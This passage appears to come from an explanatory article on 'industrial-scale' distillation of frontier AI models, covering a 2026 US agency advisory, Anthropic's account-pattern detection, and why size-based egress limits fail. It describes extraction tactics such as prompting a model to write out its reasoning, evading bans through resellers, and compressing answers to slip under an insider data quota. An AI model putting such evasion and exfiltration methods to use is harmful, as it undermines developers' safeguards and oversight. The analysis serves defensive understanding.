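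The US government made a broader accusation on September 8, 2026, when the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory on "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" by Chinese companies. The advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude and models made by OpenAI, Google and xAI, across millions of interactions since at least late 2024. CyberScoop reported that the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

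China disputes such claims. Its embassy called a similar White House accusation in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Anthropic also has a stake in the claims, since it sells the model and presents the campaigns as a reason to keep restricting chip exports to China.

If the figures are right, defenses based on size would do almost nothing against distillation. All 16 million answers would total 64 GB, about 6 percent of the daily traffic from a data center that sends out 1 TB a day, and they would presumably have left over a much longer period. An egress limit would also have to let them through because they are customer traffic. Rerunning the model to check its answers wouldn't help either, because the answers are genuine.

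The number of requests doesn't always reveal a distiller. The accounts averaged about 690 exchanges each, which over three months would be fewer than eight a day. But Moonshot AI used hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, an average of more than 3,400 each. Anthropic looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods or tens of thousands of similar prompts aimed at one skill. It says it caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. However, closing accounts does little when a reseller can keep opening new ones.

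### What a distilled model lacks

A stolen copy of the weights can do everything the original can, while a distilled model learns only from the answers its maker collected. The distillation campaigns Anthropic describes concentrated on a few commercially useful skills. The maker also needs a capable model to start from and enough chips to train it.

A distiller can collect only what the original model outputs. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and Moonshot AI tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Someone with the weights could record every step the model takes and train away its refusals. A group that wanted help with a weapon would therefore gain much more from the weights than from answers the developer had filtered.

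Distillation can still spread dangerous abilities. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A model that learns general skills from harmless answers might apply them to harmful requests, but how far this happens in practice is unclear.

It is also unclear how closely a distilled model can match the original. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that White House adviser Michael Kratsios said distillation lets foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro nearly equals Claude Opus 5.5 at command-line work but ranks thirteenth in real users' sessions. Copying selected skills could produce this pattern, but so could training heavily on coding.

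One advantage of distilling a model over stealing it is that a distiller can switch to the latest version, while a stolen model doesn't improve unless the thief trains it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Distillation clearly favors outsiders, particularly companies and states with the computing power to train large models. But distilling an unreleased model would require inside access, and the size of the data would matter again. Under RAND's quota of 1 GB a month, one researcher would need more than five years to take out 64 GB of answers. Compressing the text with a small open model, as Rinberg and colleagues did, could cut that to about six months. To collect the answers in that time, though, the researcher would have to send the unreleased model almost 90,000 requests a day, which would be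 much easier to notice than the data leaving.
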